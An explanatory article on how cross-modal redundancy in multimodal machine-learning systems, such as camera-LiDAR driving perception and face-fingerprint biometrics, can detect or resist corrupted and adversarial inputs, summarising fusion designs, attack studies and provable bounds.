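# Cross-modal redundancy as a defence against corrupted and adversarial inputs

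## Redundant inputs, fusion and the ways an input goes wrong

Cross-modal redundancy is the overlap in what different kinds of input reveal about the same event. A video of someone speaking carries the words twice, once in the sound and again, less clearly, in the movement of the lips. A car with a camera and a laser scanner gets two measurements of the distance to the truck in front. Engineers have long used such overlap to average out noise, but it can also help defend a system against damaged or tampered inputs. The system may be able to detect a bad input by comparing it with the others, and can then ignore it or rely on it less. Whether this works depends on what information the inputs share, where the system combines them, and what went wrong with the bad one.

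A modality is a kind of input, such as images, audio, text or video. The boundaries between modalities are partly convention. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as a form of image data in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, while work on driving treats camera and LiDAR as separate modalities. Separating them is more useful for defence because the two sensors rely on different physics and often fail for different reasons.

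### Where a system combines its inputs

A self-driving car may carry a camera, a LiDAR and a radar. LiDAR gives detailed shape at short and medium range, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), while radar copes better with long range and bad weather, and the camera supplies the fine visual detail the car uses to recognise things. Fusion combines these streams into one account of the road, and it can happen early, midway or late in processing.

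Early fusion combines the raw measurements, for instance by giving every LiDAR point the colour of the camera pixel that lines up with it. This keeps all the detail, but the sensors' recorded positions and clocks must be very accurate. A camera one degree off its recorded angle misplaces an object 100 m away by about 1.7 m. In mid fusion, a separate neural network first turns each sensor's data into features (numbers that summarise what matters in the data), and the model merges those. Driving systems often merge them on a bird's-eye view, a grid laid over the ground around the car. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each sensor's data, such as "truck, 10 m ahead", and then combines the predictions.

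Late fusion copes well with the partial failure of a sensor, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), but it loses the finer links between modalities. A faint shape in the image and a few laser returns from the same spot may each be too weak to count as a detection but convincing together, and a late-fusion system discards both before it compares predictions. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found, in choosing models to attack, that most recent camera-radar models use mid fusion. The labels are used somewhat loosely, and the same paper classifies a network that joins camera and radar *features* after separate encoders as late fusion, although it is mid fusion by the definition above.

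A defender can compare modalities only where their evidence is still separate. In late fusion, the defender can compare predictions, and in mid fusion, the features just before they are merged. Early fusion leaves only raw data to compare, and a pixel and a laser return have little in common until further processing makes them comparable.

### Redundant and complementary information

LiDAR measures the distance to the truck directly, and the camera allows a rougher estimate from the truck's apparent size and position. The distance is therefore redundant information, because more than one modality carries it. The colour of a traffic light is complementary information, because only the camera detects it. If glare makes a red light look green, the LiDAR returns from the lamp housing stay the same, and the car has no other data on the colour to check the camera against.

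So redundancy belongs to a question and not to a pair of sensors. The same camera and LiDAR overlap on "how far?" and not on "what colour?". Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, make this exact with a tool from information theory. They take the total information that two inputs X₁ and X₂ provide about an answer Y, measured in bits, and split it into four parts:

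I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundant information, which either input provides on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each input, like the complementary information in the traffic light example. S is the synergy, which is information available only when both inputs are present.

Synergy is easy to overlook, and it cannot support a cross-check. In one of their test cases, each input is a random 0 or 1, and Y is 1 exactly when the two differ. Neither input alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergy and R is zero. Corrupting one input flips the answer, and the other input cannot reveal the error. If Y is instead 1 only when both inputs are 1, R is 0.31 bits and S is 0.5. The inputs now overlap somewhat, since a 0 in either one is enough to determine that Y is 0. A task can therefore allow a cross-check on only part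 of its answer, and adding a sensor does not necessarily add a check.

### How an input goes wrong

Faults form a rough ladder, on which each step up takes away something that a defence could have relied on.

The simplest failure is a missing input, such as a dead LiDAR or a camera feed that cuts out. *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient with suspected Alzheimer's disease who declines a brain scan. The gap is usually obvious, so the system can leave that source out, but the others may not be sufficient. Partial losses can be harder to notice, so *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests driving models on a LiDAR with a narrowed field of view or fewer beams, as well as on one that has failed completely.

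The next problem is random corruption, in which data still arrive but noise, weather or a faulty part has degraded them, possibly without warning. Nobody chose the damage, so it is not aimed at the model's weak points, but it changes from moment to moment. Zhang and colleagues note that an ordinary colour image becomes less informative than a thermal one in low light, so a ranking of sensors made at noon may be wrong by evening.

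Random corruption can also affect more than one modality. In the weather simulations of *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, fog alters the camera images and deletes LiDAR points, snow adds false points, and only night, of the five conditions, leaves the LiDAR untouched. Faults can also compound. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of camera, LiDAR and radar faults, includes a case where out-of-sync frames and delayed radar echoes together produce duplicate targets. Sometimes every input is sound but the inputs do not belong together, like a photograph posted with an irrelevant caption. A test for disagreement would still raise an alarm.

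An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make the model's answer wrong. A *bounded* perturbation must also stay within a fixed size limit, usually written ε, such as a maximum change to the brightness of any pixel.

In a single-source attack the attacker may change only one modality. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define it as the change δ to input i that solves

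maximise L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y the correct answer, x₋ᵢ all the other inputs, left clean, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Random noise of size ε is one draw from a huge number of possible changes, most of them fairly harmless, whereas the attacker searches for the change that maximises the loss. Yang and colleagues set ε at 8/256 of the pixel scale for video frames in one task, and for text they let the attacker replace one word per sentence. They argue that the single-source case deserves study because several sensors seldom fail at once unless something physically couples them. NIST warns that redundancy alone does not necessarily make a model more robust to an attack on a single source.

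The most capable attackers change several modalities at once. Every cross-check assumes that some clean input remains to compare against, and these attacks can remove it. If an attacker makes the camera and the LiDAR wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement to detect. Researchers have already built efficient attacks of this kind, and NIST concludes that defences designed only around single-modality perturbations are unlikely to be robust.

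Attackers differ in how much they know about a defence as well as in how much of the input they can change. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines such an attack as restricted only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker may do. Against a system that discards whichever modality disagrees, an adaptive attacker would look for a change that produces the wrong answer while keeping the modalities in apparent agreement, or one that makes the system discard a clean sensor.

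Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had already tried adaptive attacks. A defence tested only against noise, or only against attacks designed for an undefended model, has passed a much easier test.

### The classical weighting rule

The oldest answer to unequal inputs is to average them, giving the better ones more say. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance x. Their readings are x₁ and x₂, each equal to x plus an error. The errors average out to zero, are independent of each other, and have known variances σ₁² and σ₂² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of an error). Combine the readings with a weight w:

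x̂ = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

Because the weights add up to 1, the combined estimate is right on average whatever w is. Its variance does depend on w:

Var(x̂) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

To find the smallest variance, set the derivative with respect to w to zero. That gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², and so

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each source's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, a quantity known as its precision. The variance of the result is σ₁²σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is smaller than either of the originals, so even a poor second sensor helps a little. *State Estimation* (2026) obtains the same formula for estimates of several quantities at once, with matrices in place of variances, and points out that this weighted average is essentially what the update step of a Kalman filter computes. (The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a changing state from noisy measurements.)

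For example, the camera puts the truck at 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the LiDAR puts it at 10.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the precisions are 1 and 4, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The fused estimate is 0.2 × 10.0 + 0.8 × 10.6 = 10.48 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 m.

People appear to do something very similar. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) asked four observers to judge the height of a raised ridge, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, feeling it between finger and thumb, or doing both. A display showed the ridge and two force-feedback devices simulated its feel, so the experimenters could blur the visual ridge with noise and make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm.

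They first measured each sense separately. Observers could detect a height difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch, and by sight 4% with no noise and 20% with the most noise. If those thresholds are treated as standard deviations, the rule predicts that vision should get a weight of roughly 0.8 when the picture is clean and 0.15 when it is noisiest. When observers used both senses, their judgements shifted from the seen height towards the felt one as noise increased, much as predicted, and they could tell heights apart about as finely as the formula for the combined variance implies. The noise level changed at random between trials, so the observers must have reset the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

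This result covers only small conflicts between the senses. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and no observer noticed any conflict. Ernst and Banks suggested that with a larger gap people might start to discount one of the senses, which the inverse-variance rule never does.

Suppose the car's LiDAR reading jumps to 14.6 m, through a fault or an attack, while its stated standard deviation stays at 0.5 m. The weights then stay at 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate moves to 0.2 × 10.0 + 0.8 × 14.6 = 13.68 m. The extra 4 m in the LiDAR reading adds 3.2 m to the estimate. In general, an error of d in one source moves the estimate by that source's weight times d, with no upper limit, so corrupting the most precise sensor does the most harm.

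Worse, the formula for the variance does not contain the readings, so the system still reports a standard deviation of 0.45 m, as it did when the sensors agreed. The two readings are now 4.6 m apart. If both stated precisions were correct, a gap that large would occur roughly once in 25,000 measurements. The gap is therefore evidence that something is wrong, but the rule does not use it.

The rule assumes that errors are not deliberate, that their size is known, and that they are independent between sources. An attacker violates the first assumption. A sensor that degrades without any change in its stated precision violates the second, as can a neural network whose confidence is poorly calibrated. Fog that affects both sensors violates the third. If the camera and LiDAR errors had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation of the combined estimate would be 0.53 m instead of 0.45 m,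 even without an attacker.

When two sources disagree widely, identifying which is wrong takes a third source or outside knowledge of how each sensor fails. Suppose the radar also puts the truck near 10 m. The system can then *reject* the LiDAR and decide from the camera and radar alone. It can *reweight* the LiDAR, treating it as less precise than specified; raising its standard deviation from 0.5 m to 4 m would bring the camera-LiDAR average back to 10.27 m. Or it can *route* the scene through a part of the model that uses the sensors still working properly.

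## Why one bad input can overturn several good ones

Rejecting, reweighting and routing all need an extra mechanism to detect the bad reading and act on it. Many people think this is unnecessary because the sound inputs will outvote the bad one.

### Fake fingers and fake faces

A multimodal biometric system checks a person's identity from several traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. For each trait, a matcher scores how well a new sample matches a stored one, and a fusion rule combines the scores into a decision to accept or refuse the person. In simulations from 2009 and 2010, faking one trait could be enough to fool such a system. Researchers had previously regarded these systems as intrinsically safer than single-trait ones, reasoning that an impostor would have to fake every trait. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera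 and colleagues, 2016) traces the first doubts about that view to those simulations.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated spoofing attacks using face and fingerprint scores from 517 people in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014). The system combined the two scores using a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of seeing them from a genuine user by the probability of seeing them from an impostor. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. To imitate a perfect fake, they replaced the impostor's score on one trait with a genuine user's score. The system accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face and about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint, even though the face in the second case was still the impostor's own.

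It is pessimistic to assume that fakes are perfect. The 2016 study by Biggio and colleagues found that fakes usually score between an impostor and a genuine user, and that the material greatly affects the score. They described each fake's score as a blend of a genuine score and an impostor's score. The chance that the genuine score made up more than half of the blend was about 0.3% for the weakest group of fake fingerprints, which included alginate ones, and 36% for the strongest, which included latex ones. For faces, it ranged from 0.01% to 99%.

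They then tried fakes that had played no part in building this model: fingerprints moulded in materials such as gelatin and silicone, and faces shown as printed photographs or on a mobile screen. They set every fusion rule to turn away 2% of genuine users. A rule that simply added the two scores let in practically no ordinary impostors, but it accepted 23.2% of those with a fake fingerprint and 15.3% of those with a fake face. (These averages hide a lot of variation. Both have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across random splits of the data.)

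Another tested rule applies the original reasoning directly by using only the lower of the two scores, so both traits have to match. It accepted 53.5% of the fake fingerprints, more than twice as many as the sum. Genuine users sometimes give a poor face image or a smudged print, so the rule needs a low threshold to avoid rejecting them. That threshold can also let an impostor's real face pass.

### How one score outweighs two

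A classifier typically gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A margin of 0 means 50%, and a positive margin favours the right answer.

Suppose that three modalities each produce a margin. Two are clean and favour the right answer by +2. An attacker has changed the third, which gives −9. A late-fusion system that averages the logits gets

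(2 + 2 − 9)/3 ≈ −1.67

and chooses the wrong answer, with a probability of only 0.16 for the right one. If it converts each margin to a probability first and then averages, it gets

(0.88 + 0.88 + 0.0001)/3 ≈ 0.59

and chooses the right answer from exactly the same evidence.

The difference arises because a logit margin is the logarithm of the odds, so adding margins multiplies the odds. The two clean modalities each favour the right answer by about 7.4 to 1, or 55 to 1 together, but the attacked one opposes it by about 8,100 to 1. Multiplying the odds is correct for uncorrupted, independent evidence, where one very strong piece should outweigh two weak ones. The likelihood-ratio rule in the fingerprint simulation did the same. The flaw, as with the inverse-variance average, is that nothing limits a single source's influence. Adding clean modalities would not fix this, because one attacked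 modality at −21 would outweigh ten clean ones at +2.

A probability cannot go below zero, so under the second rule, which averages probabilities, an attacker who controls one of three modalities can only reduce its contribution to zero. This gives modest protection, provided the attacker cannot also reach a second modality or the fusion weights. If the two clean modalities were each less than 75% sure of the right answer, the average would fall below one half and the answer would be wrong. With only two modalities, a clean probability of 0.88 and an attacked one of 0 average to 0.44, which also gives the wrong answer. The sum rule in the biometric tests had the same problem. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, but it combined only two traits, so corrupting one left no clean majority.

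Mid fusion often contains a similar sum. A common design joins the feature lists of all the modalities end to end (concatenation) and passes the result to another layer. If that layer is a weighted sum, the fused score is one contribution from the audio plus one from the video. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to prove that, for some input, a change to one modality can alter the fused model's answer even though a model using that modality alone would withstand a change of that size.

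Their proof considers a case in which a negative score is correct. The audio correctly contributes −s, and the video wrongly contributes +t. If s is smaller than t, the fused model is wrong even without an attack. If instead s = 3 and t = 2, the fused score is −1, which is correct. To fool an audio-only model, an attacker would have to raise the audio score from −3 to 0. Because the score changes continuously with the input, it passes through −1 on the way. At that point the fused score is −1 + 2 = +1, so the fused model is already wrong.

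This result depends heavily on the assumption that the video was already wrong. If the video had contributed −2 instead, raising the audio to 0 would have left the fused score at −2, and the attacker would have had to push the audio past +2. Agreement between clean modalities therefore does make an attack harder, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem shows only that some bad case exists. It does not establish how far a small change to a real input can push one modality's score, which has to be measured by experiment.

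### What training leaves out

Ordinary training does little to limit one modality's influence. A model learns by reducing its loss on clean examples, and the loss depends only on the fused answer. If two models give identical answers on all the training data, their losses are equal, even if a slight change to the audio would make one of them fail. Training therefore does not favour the more robust model.

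In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour image and a thermal one. They scored the model by how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones. When an attack changed each pixel by up to 10 of its 255 brightness levels, the model kept 53% of its clean score if only the colour image was attacked and 55% if only the thermal image was. With changes of up to 40 levels, it kept 29% and 33%. Attacking both images at that strength left 27%, so keeping one image clean helped very little. They attribute the vulnerability to models optimised for prediction picking up features that are useful but fragile.

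### Two clean inputs against one

When a system has one colour camera and one thermal camera, an attack on either corrupts half of the evidence. Yang and colleagues trained three-modality models on clean data for three tasks, then attacked one modality at a time, leaving the other two clean. The kitchen task was to name what someone was doing in a video by choosing one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. The driving task was to find cars, scored by average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The third task was to decide whether a film reviewer's remarks were positive or negative.

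The table gives their results for models that concatenate features. The oracle is a separate model trained without the attacked modality, so its score shows how well a model can do with only the two clean inputs.

| Task and measure | Attacked modality | Clean score | Score under attack | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, % correct | Video frames | 30.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 30.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
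| | Audio | 30.2 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Cars, average precision | Camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 93.5 | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 93.5 | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews, % correct | Audio | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 |

The car results are the most striking because the three inputs overlap so much. Any two of them were enough for a score above 90, yet adding a corrupted third brought it below 15. In the film reviews, replacing one word per sentence reduced accuracy to below the 50% expected from guessing.

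A late-fusion version of the kitchen model, which averaged logits as in the example above, did no better, falling from 27.6% to 0.0% whichever modality the attacker chose.

Two further tests help to locate the fault. In one, the attacker changed a modality's features after the model had extracted them, and kitchen accuracy again fell to 0.0%. The trouble therefore does not lie only in the networks that read the raw inputs. In the other, the attacker did not know how the model fused its inputs or what the other two modalities contained. The attacker worked out the change on a single-modality classifier and then fed the altered input to the fused model. This is a transfer attack, and it left accuracy between 0.1% and 0.5%. It was not quite the work of an outsider, since the classifier used the same feature extractor as the target. Still, knowledge of one branch was enough to defeat the whole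 model. (The same team went on to build a defence that detects and excludes the inconsistent modality.)

These models date from 2021, and their exact scores are now mainly of historical interest, but recent camera-radar models still usually use mid fusion.

### When a false input is worse than none

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, compared a model that fused vision and sound with models trained on only one of them. The task was to recognise an instrument from a video frame and the accompanying sound. Fusion helped on clean clips, where the fused model scored 88.5%, the vision-only model 81.7% and the sound-only model 59.6%.

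Then they attacked only the sound. Under the strongest of their three attacks, the fused model's accuracy dropped to 6.7%, while the vision-only model would still have scored 81.7%. When they attacked only the picture, the fused model scored 1.9%, against 59.6% for the sound-only model. On a second dataset, of 27 everyday activities, the fused model's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 3.9% with the sound attacked and to 1.6% with the picture attacked.

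They also tried five ways of fusing sound and vision, under a weaker attack. With the sound attacked, accuracy ranged from 28.9% to 51.9%. Plain concatenation did best, even though two of the other designs had learned gates that can scale a modality up or down. The test set had only 104 clips, so each clip was worth about one percentage point and small differences between designs mean little. But all five designs scored far below the vision-only model's 81.7%, and that gap is too large to attribute to the small test set.

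A fused model can also survive an attack on one input because it barely uses that input. On another version of the activities dataset, Li and colleagues found that attacking the sound lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.6%. The model would have looked robust if they had tested only that attack, but attacking the video lowered accuracy to 6.6%. The model relied almost entirely on the video, so attacking the sound did little damage, and the sound could do little to compensate when the video was attacked.

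The results on AudioSet, a collection of about two million short clips labelled by sound, are more favourable to fusion. Without an attack, the fused model scored 0.427 in mean average precision (average precision averaged over all the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1). With the sound attacked, it scored 0.310, while an audio-only model scored 0.183, so the video partly protected the fused model. But the video also gave attackers a second input to target. When it was attacked, the fused model scored 0.339, less than the 0.383 that the audio-only model reached on clean sound.

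### Camera attacks on cars that also have LiDAR

LiDAR usually contributes more than the camera to detecting objects in three dimensions. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attack on the camera alone could still harm detection in six camera-LiDAR detectors. Using 375 frames of real driving data, they added a printed-looking pattern, known as an adversarial patch, to the camera images and left the LiDAR data clean.

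The outcome depended on where the patch was. When it lay on the road, four of the six detectors were practically unaffected. The other two, both called BEVFusion but built by different teams, became much worse at detecting nearby objects. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for one and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. Both merge camera and LiDAR features on a bird's-eye grid, which the other four do not, so the fusion design probably matters, though six models are too few to be sure.

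A patch on the object worked against all six fused models. Their average detection score for the target, meaning their confidence that the object was there, fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of everything else in the scene hardly changed. A camera-only detector's score fell from 0.955 to 0.095. With clean LiDAR returns from the same object, the fused models therefore kept about a fifth of their confidence, compared with a tenth for the camera-only model.

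Cheng and colleagues also photographed real pedestrians with a printed patch and put the photographs into 30 existing frames. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recordings, which had people in similar positions, so the experiment tested the printed patch but not a complete car on the road.

Redundancy does sometimes protect against a corrupted input. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who inject false LiDAR points without knowing anything about the car's software. Simple versions of this attack had worked well against LiDAR-only detectors, but they succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion systems because the camera showed nothing where the false object was supposed to be.

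The same team then placed the false points so that they matched the camera image. A single image shows a vehicle's direction much better than its distance, so points at a false distance can still match it. All eight of the systems they tested were significantly vulnerable to this version of the attack, including the five that combined camera and LiDAR.

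## What redundancy can guarantee: how many false sources and how large a change

The false LiDAR points that matched the camera image worked because no other sensor contradicted them. To guarantee in advance that certain attacks will fail, however clever the attacker, a defender must assume some limit on what the attacker can do. The limit can be on how many sources the attacker controls, with those sources free to report anything, or on how much the attacker can change the inputs.

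### Detecting a false source and identifying it

Two sources are enough to detect a fault but not to identify which source is wrong. Suppose the camera puts the truck at 10 m and the LiDAR puts it at 14.6 m, a gap too large for their normal errors. At least one of them is wrong, but the car would get the same two readings if the truck were at 10 m and the LiDAR were false, or if the truck were at 14.6 m and the camera were false. No calculation on those readings can tell the two cases apart.

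The radar reading near 10 m settled the matter only if we assume that at most one sensor was false. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, connect this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit twice, a receiver who gets 01 knows that there was an error but not which bit was sent. If the sender transmits every bit three times, a receiver who gets 001 can tell that the original was 000, as long as only one copy changed. With more copies, the receiver can detect an error if at least one copy is intact, but can correct it only if a majority are.

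Real readings never match exactly, so a vote has to allow for error. Keith Marzullo's 1984 doctoral thesis gave a method for setting a clock from several unreliable time sources. Each source supplies an interval that should contain the true value, and the method finds the values that lie in the most intervals. A refined version is now part of the protocol that synchronises computer clocks over the internet.

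For example, three sources might report the intervals [8,12], [11,13] and [14,15]. The method sorts the end points and moves upwards through them with a counter that starts at zero, adding one where an interval begins and subtracting one where an interval ends. The counter reaches 1 at 8 and 2 at 11, falls to 1 at 12 and 0 at 13, and rises only to 1 in the last interval. No value lies in all three intervals, but every value in [11,12] lies in two, so the method returns [11,12] and treats the third source as false.

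If at most one source is false, the true value lies in at least two of the three intervals, so here it must be in [11,12]. Any value that lies in two of the intervals lies in at least one sound interval, so an attacker who controls one source cannot move the estimate outside the range that a sound source allows, as they could with the inverse-variance average.

The method can still mislead. If three sources report [8,9], [8,12] and [10,12], then [8,9] and [10,12] are each consistent with two sources, because [8,12] contains both. If they report [10,12], [11,13] and [11.99,13], all three agree on [11.99,12], but if one of them might be false, the true value could be anywhere in [11,13], where at least two intervals overlap. An attacker could exploit this misleading precision by reporting a very small interval inside the region where the others agree. The safe procedure is to keep every value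 that enough sources support, even when that makes the answer less precise.

### Why the state must survive the loss of 2s sensors

The time sources all measure the same thing, but in a machine one sensor may measure position and another speed, so it is less obvious what counts as a majority. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, give an exact condition for systems that follow known linear equations. The state is the list of quantities to be recovered, such as a car's position and speed. An attacker controls a fixed set of up to s of the p sensors and may add any error, however large, to their readings. The other sensors have no noise.

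When s sensors are false, the system can recover the state exactly if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine the state after the removal of *any* 2s sensors.

Suppose two states, A and B, could each explain the same readings with at most s false sensors, though not necessarily the same ones. The two sets of false sensors together contain at most 2s sensors. Every other sensor is sound under both explanations, so its readings fit both A and B. If these remaining sensors determine the state, A and B must be the same.

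Now suppose that removing some group of 2s sensors leaves states A and B indistinguishable. If the true state is A, the attacker can make half of the group report what they would report in state B. The same readings would appear if the true state were B and the attacker had made the other half report what they would report in state A. No algorithm can tell which happened, however much computing power it has.

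Recovery is therefore impossible when an attacker controls half or more of the sensors. If two of four sensors are false, s is two, and removing 2s sensors leaves none. Detection alone is easier. It requires that the state can still be determined after removing any s sensors, because an attack goes unnoticed only if s altered sensors can make all the readings fit a wrong state.

The sensors may use a series of readings, so a position sensor alone can determine both the car's position and its speed, but a speed sensor can't determine position without a known starting point. A car with two position sensors and one speed sensor therefore fails the condition for a single attacker. If the two position readings always differ by 4 m, the speed reading fits both, so it can't be used to tell which is wrong.

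Noise weakens the guarantee, because a small disagreement between sensors may come from noise alone. Mishra and colleagues therefore look for a group of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, stay consistent with the group's own estimate. With three noisy sensors measuring one quantity, one of them attacked, they look for a consistent pair. That pair may include the attacked sensor if the attack is too weak to raise the estimation error noticeably, but such an attack does little harm.

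Mishra and colleagues also prove a limit on accuracy. Suppose an oracle is given a list of the k false sensors and uses only the rest. Its error is largest when the attacker has taken the k sensors whose loss increases the error most, and no method can guarantee a smaller error than that. They show that their search achieves this limit over a long enough period, assuming that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed and that the attacker cannot foresee future noise. Checking every group of sensors takes longer as the number of sensors grows, but this is a minor problem with three or four modalities.

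### Modalities that are not sufficient alone

For three modalities and one attacker, 2s is two, so the answer must be recoverable from any one modality alone. This is a much stronger requirement than having three inputs that all carry some relevant information. The car-finding models that Yang, Lin and colleagues attacked scored above 90 with any one input removed, which is the condition for detecting a single false input. Identifying the false input requires a good score with any two removed, and their oracle results do not cover that case.

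Many tasks clearly lack the redundancy needed to correct a false source. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, trained a model to name a dish from a photograph and its recipe text. It was right 82.2% of the time with both inputs and 78.3% with the text alone, but only 5.0% with the photograph alone. If an attacker replaced the recipe with one for another dish, the model would read the photograph far too poorly to correct the error.

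Such scores depend on the model and can understate how much information a modality contains. In the same study, a model that recognised actions from video and sound scored 64.3% with both inputs and 23.0% without the sound. A different training method raised the score without sound to 59.1% on the same data, so the video contained much more usable information than the first model had learned to extract. Better training can therefore make modalities more redundant in practice, but it cannot add information that the inputs lack.

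When a modality is not sufficient alone, redundancy provides only a statistical defence. A network can learn how the modalities normally agree and identify the one that disagrees, which may work on most inputs. This cannot guarantee protection against every false reading, because some false readings fit the clean evidence as well as the truth does.

### A limit on the size of the change

An attacker who can alter an input only slightly may be unable to change the answer even if no modality is sufficient alone. The same paper by Yang, Wei and colleagues derives a size below which every attack must fail, for a model that concatenates the features of two modalities and feeds them to a linear classifier. Three quantities matter for each modality:

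- ζ is its margin, meaning how far its features lie on the correct side of the boundary between the right answer and the closest wrong one.
- c is the weight that the classifier gives to that margin.
- τ is its Lipschitz constant, the most that the margin can change for each unit of change in the input.

With the subscripts 1 and 2 for the modalities, and β for a fixed offset between the two answers, the smallest successful change R satisfies

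R ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

The numerator is the model's lead for the right answer on the clean input. To change the answer, an attacker has to reduce this lead to zero. Changing the first input by d₁ can remove at most c₁τ₁d₁ of the lead, and changing the second by d₂ can remove at most c₂τ₂d₂. The bound is the smallest overall change, √(d₁² + d₂²), for which these two amounts could add up to the whole lead. If the attacker can change only the first input, the denominator is c₁τ₁.

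Suppose sound contributes 3 to the lead, video contributes 2, and β = 0. Let c₁τ₁ be 4 for sound and c₂τ₂ be 1 for video. An attack on the video alone needs a change of at least 5/1 = 5. An attack on the sound alone needs only 5/4 = 1.25, and an attack on both needs 5/√17, or about 1.21. Being able to change the video as well barely helps the attacker, because the sound is already so easy to exploit.

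Halving the weight on the sound reduces its contribution to 1.5 and the lead to 3.5, but it also halves c₁τ₁ to 2, so the sound attack now needs a change of 1.75. The model is less confident on clean inputs but harder to fool. As in the proof by Li and colleagues, a clean second modality helps only if it favours the right answer.

Ordinary training tends to produce the unbalanced case. Once one modality predicts well enough, training does little to improve the model's use of the other, so the model gives the first a large weight and leaves the second with a small margin. In the action-recognition test, an attack of size 1 lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 61.6% when applied to the video and to 11.0% when applied to the sound. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* found a similar imbalance across five fusion designs. Moderate changes to the camera images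 caused severe losses and changes to the radar points caused smaller ones, though there is no common scale for comparing the two kinds of change.

### Training to enlarge the bound

The margins and weights are hard to improve separately in an ordinary classifier, because both depend on the same matrix. *Certifiable robust multi-modal training*, the method that Yang, Wei and colleagues propose, separates them. For each modality, it forces the directions that represent different classes to have length one and to be at right angles to each other, and it stores the modality's weights as separate numbers. Training then has two steps:

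1. Train the whole model to give correct answers, with an extra penalty that enlarges the smallest margins. This pushes the model to learn from the modality it would otherwise neglect.
2. Freeze everything except the weights, and adjust those to make the bound as large as possible on average.

In the action-recognition test, the method raised accuracy on clean inputs from 64.3% to 75.8%. Accuracy rose from 11.0% to 32.7% under the sound attack and from 61.6% to 68.2% under the video attack. Combining the method with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples, raised accuracy under the sound attack to 46.4%.

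The gains were uneven. On a second dataset, UCF101, which pairs video frames with motion, the method alone raised accuracy under a strong attack on both inputs only from 43.1% to 43.3%. Adversarial training alone reached 59.8%, and adding the method raised this to 60.2%, so adversarial training provided most of the protection there.

These percentages are also accuracies under particular attacks, and a better attack might lower them. The bound covers every attack below a certain size, but only if τ is an upper limit, and Yang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant is demanding to compute. The simple form of the bound also doesn't fit a model whose modalities interact before the final layer. For a transformer in which sound and video interact throughout, the researchers applied only the first training step, and accuracy under the strong attack on both inputs rose from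 32.6% to 34.0%.

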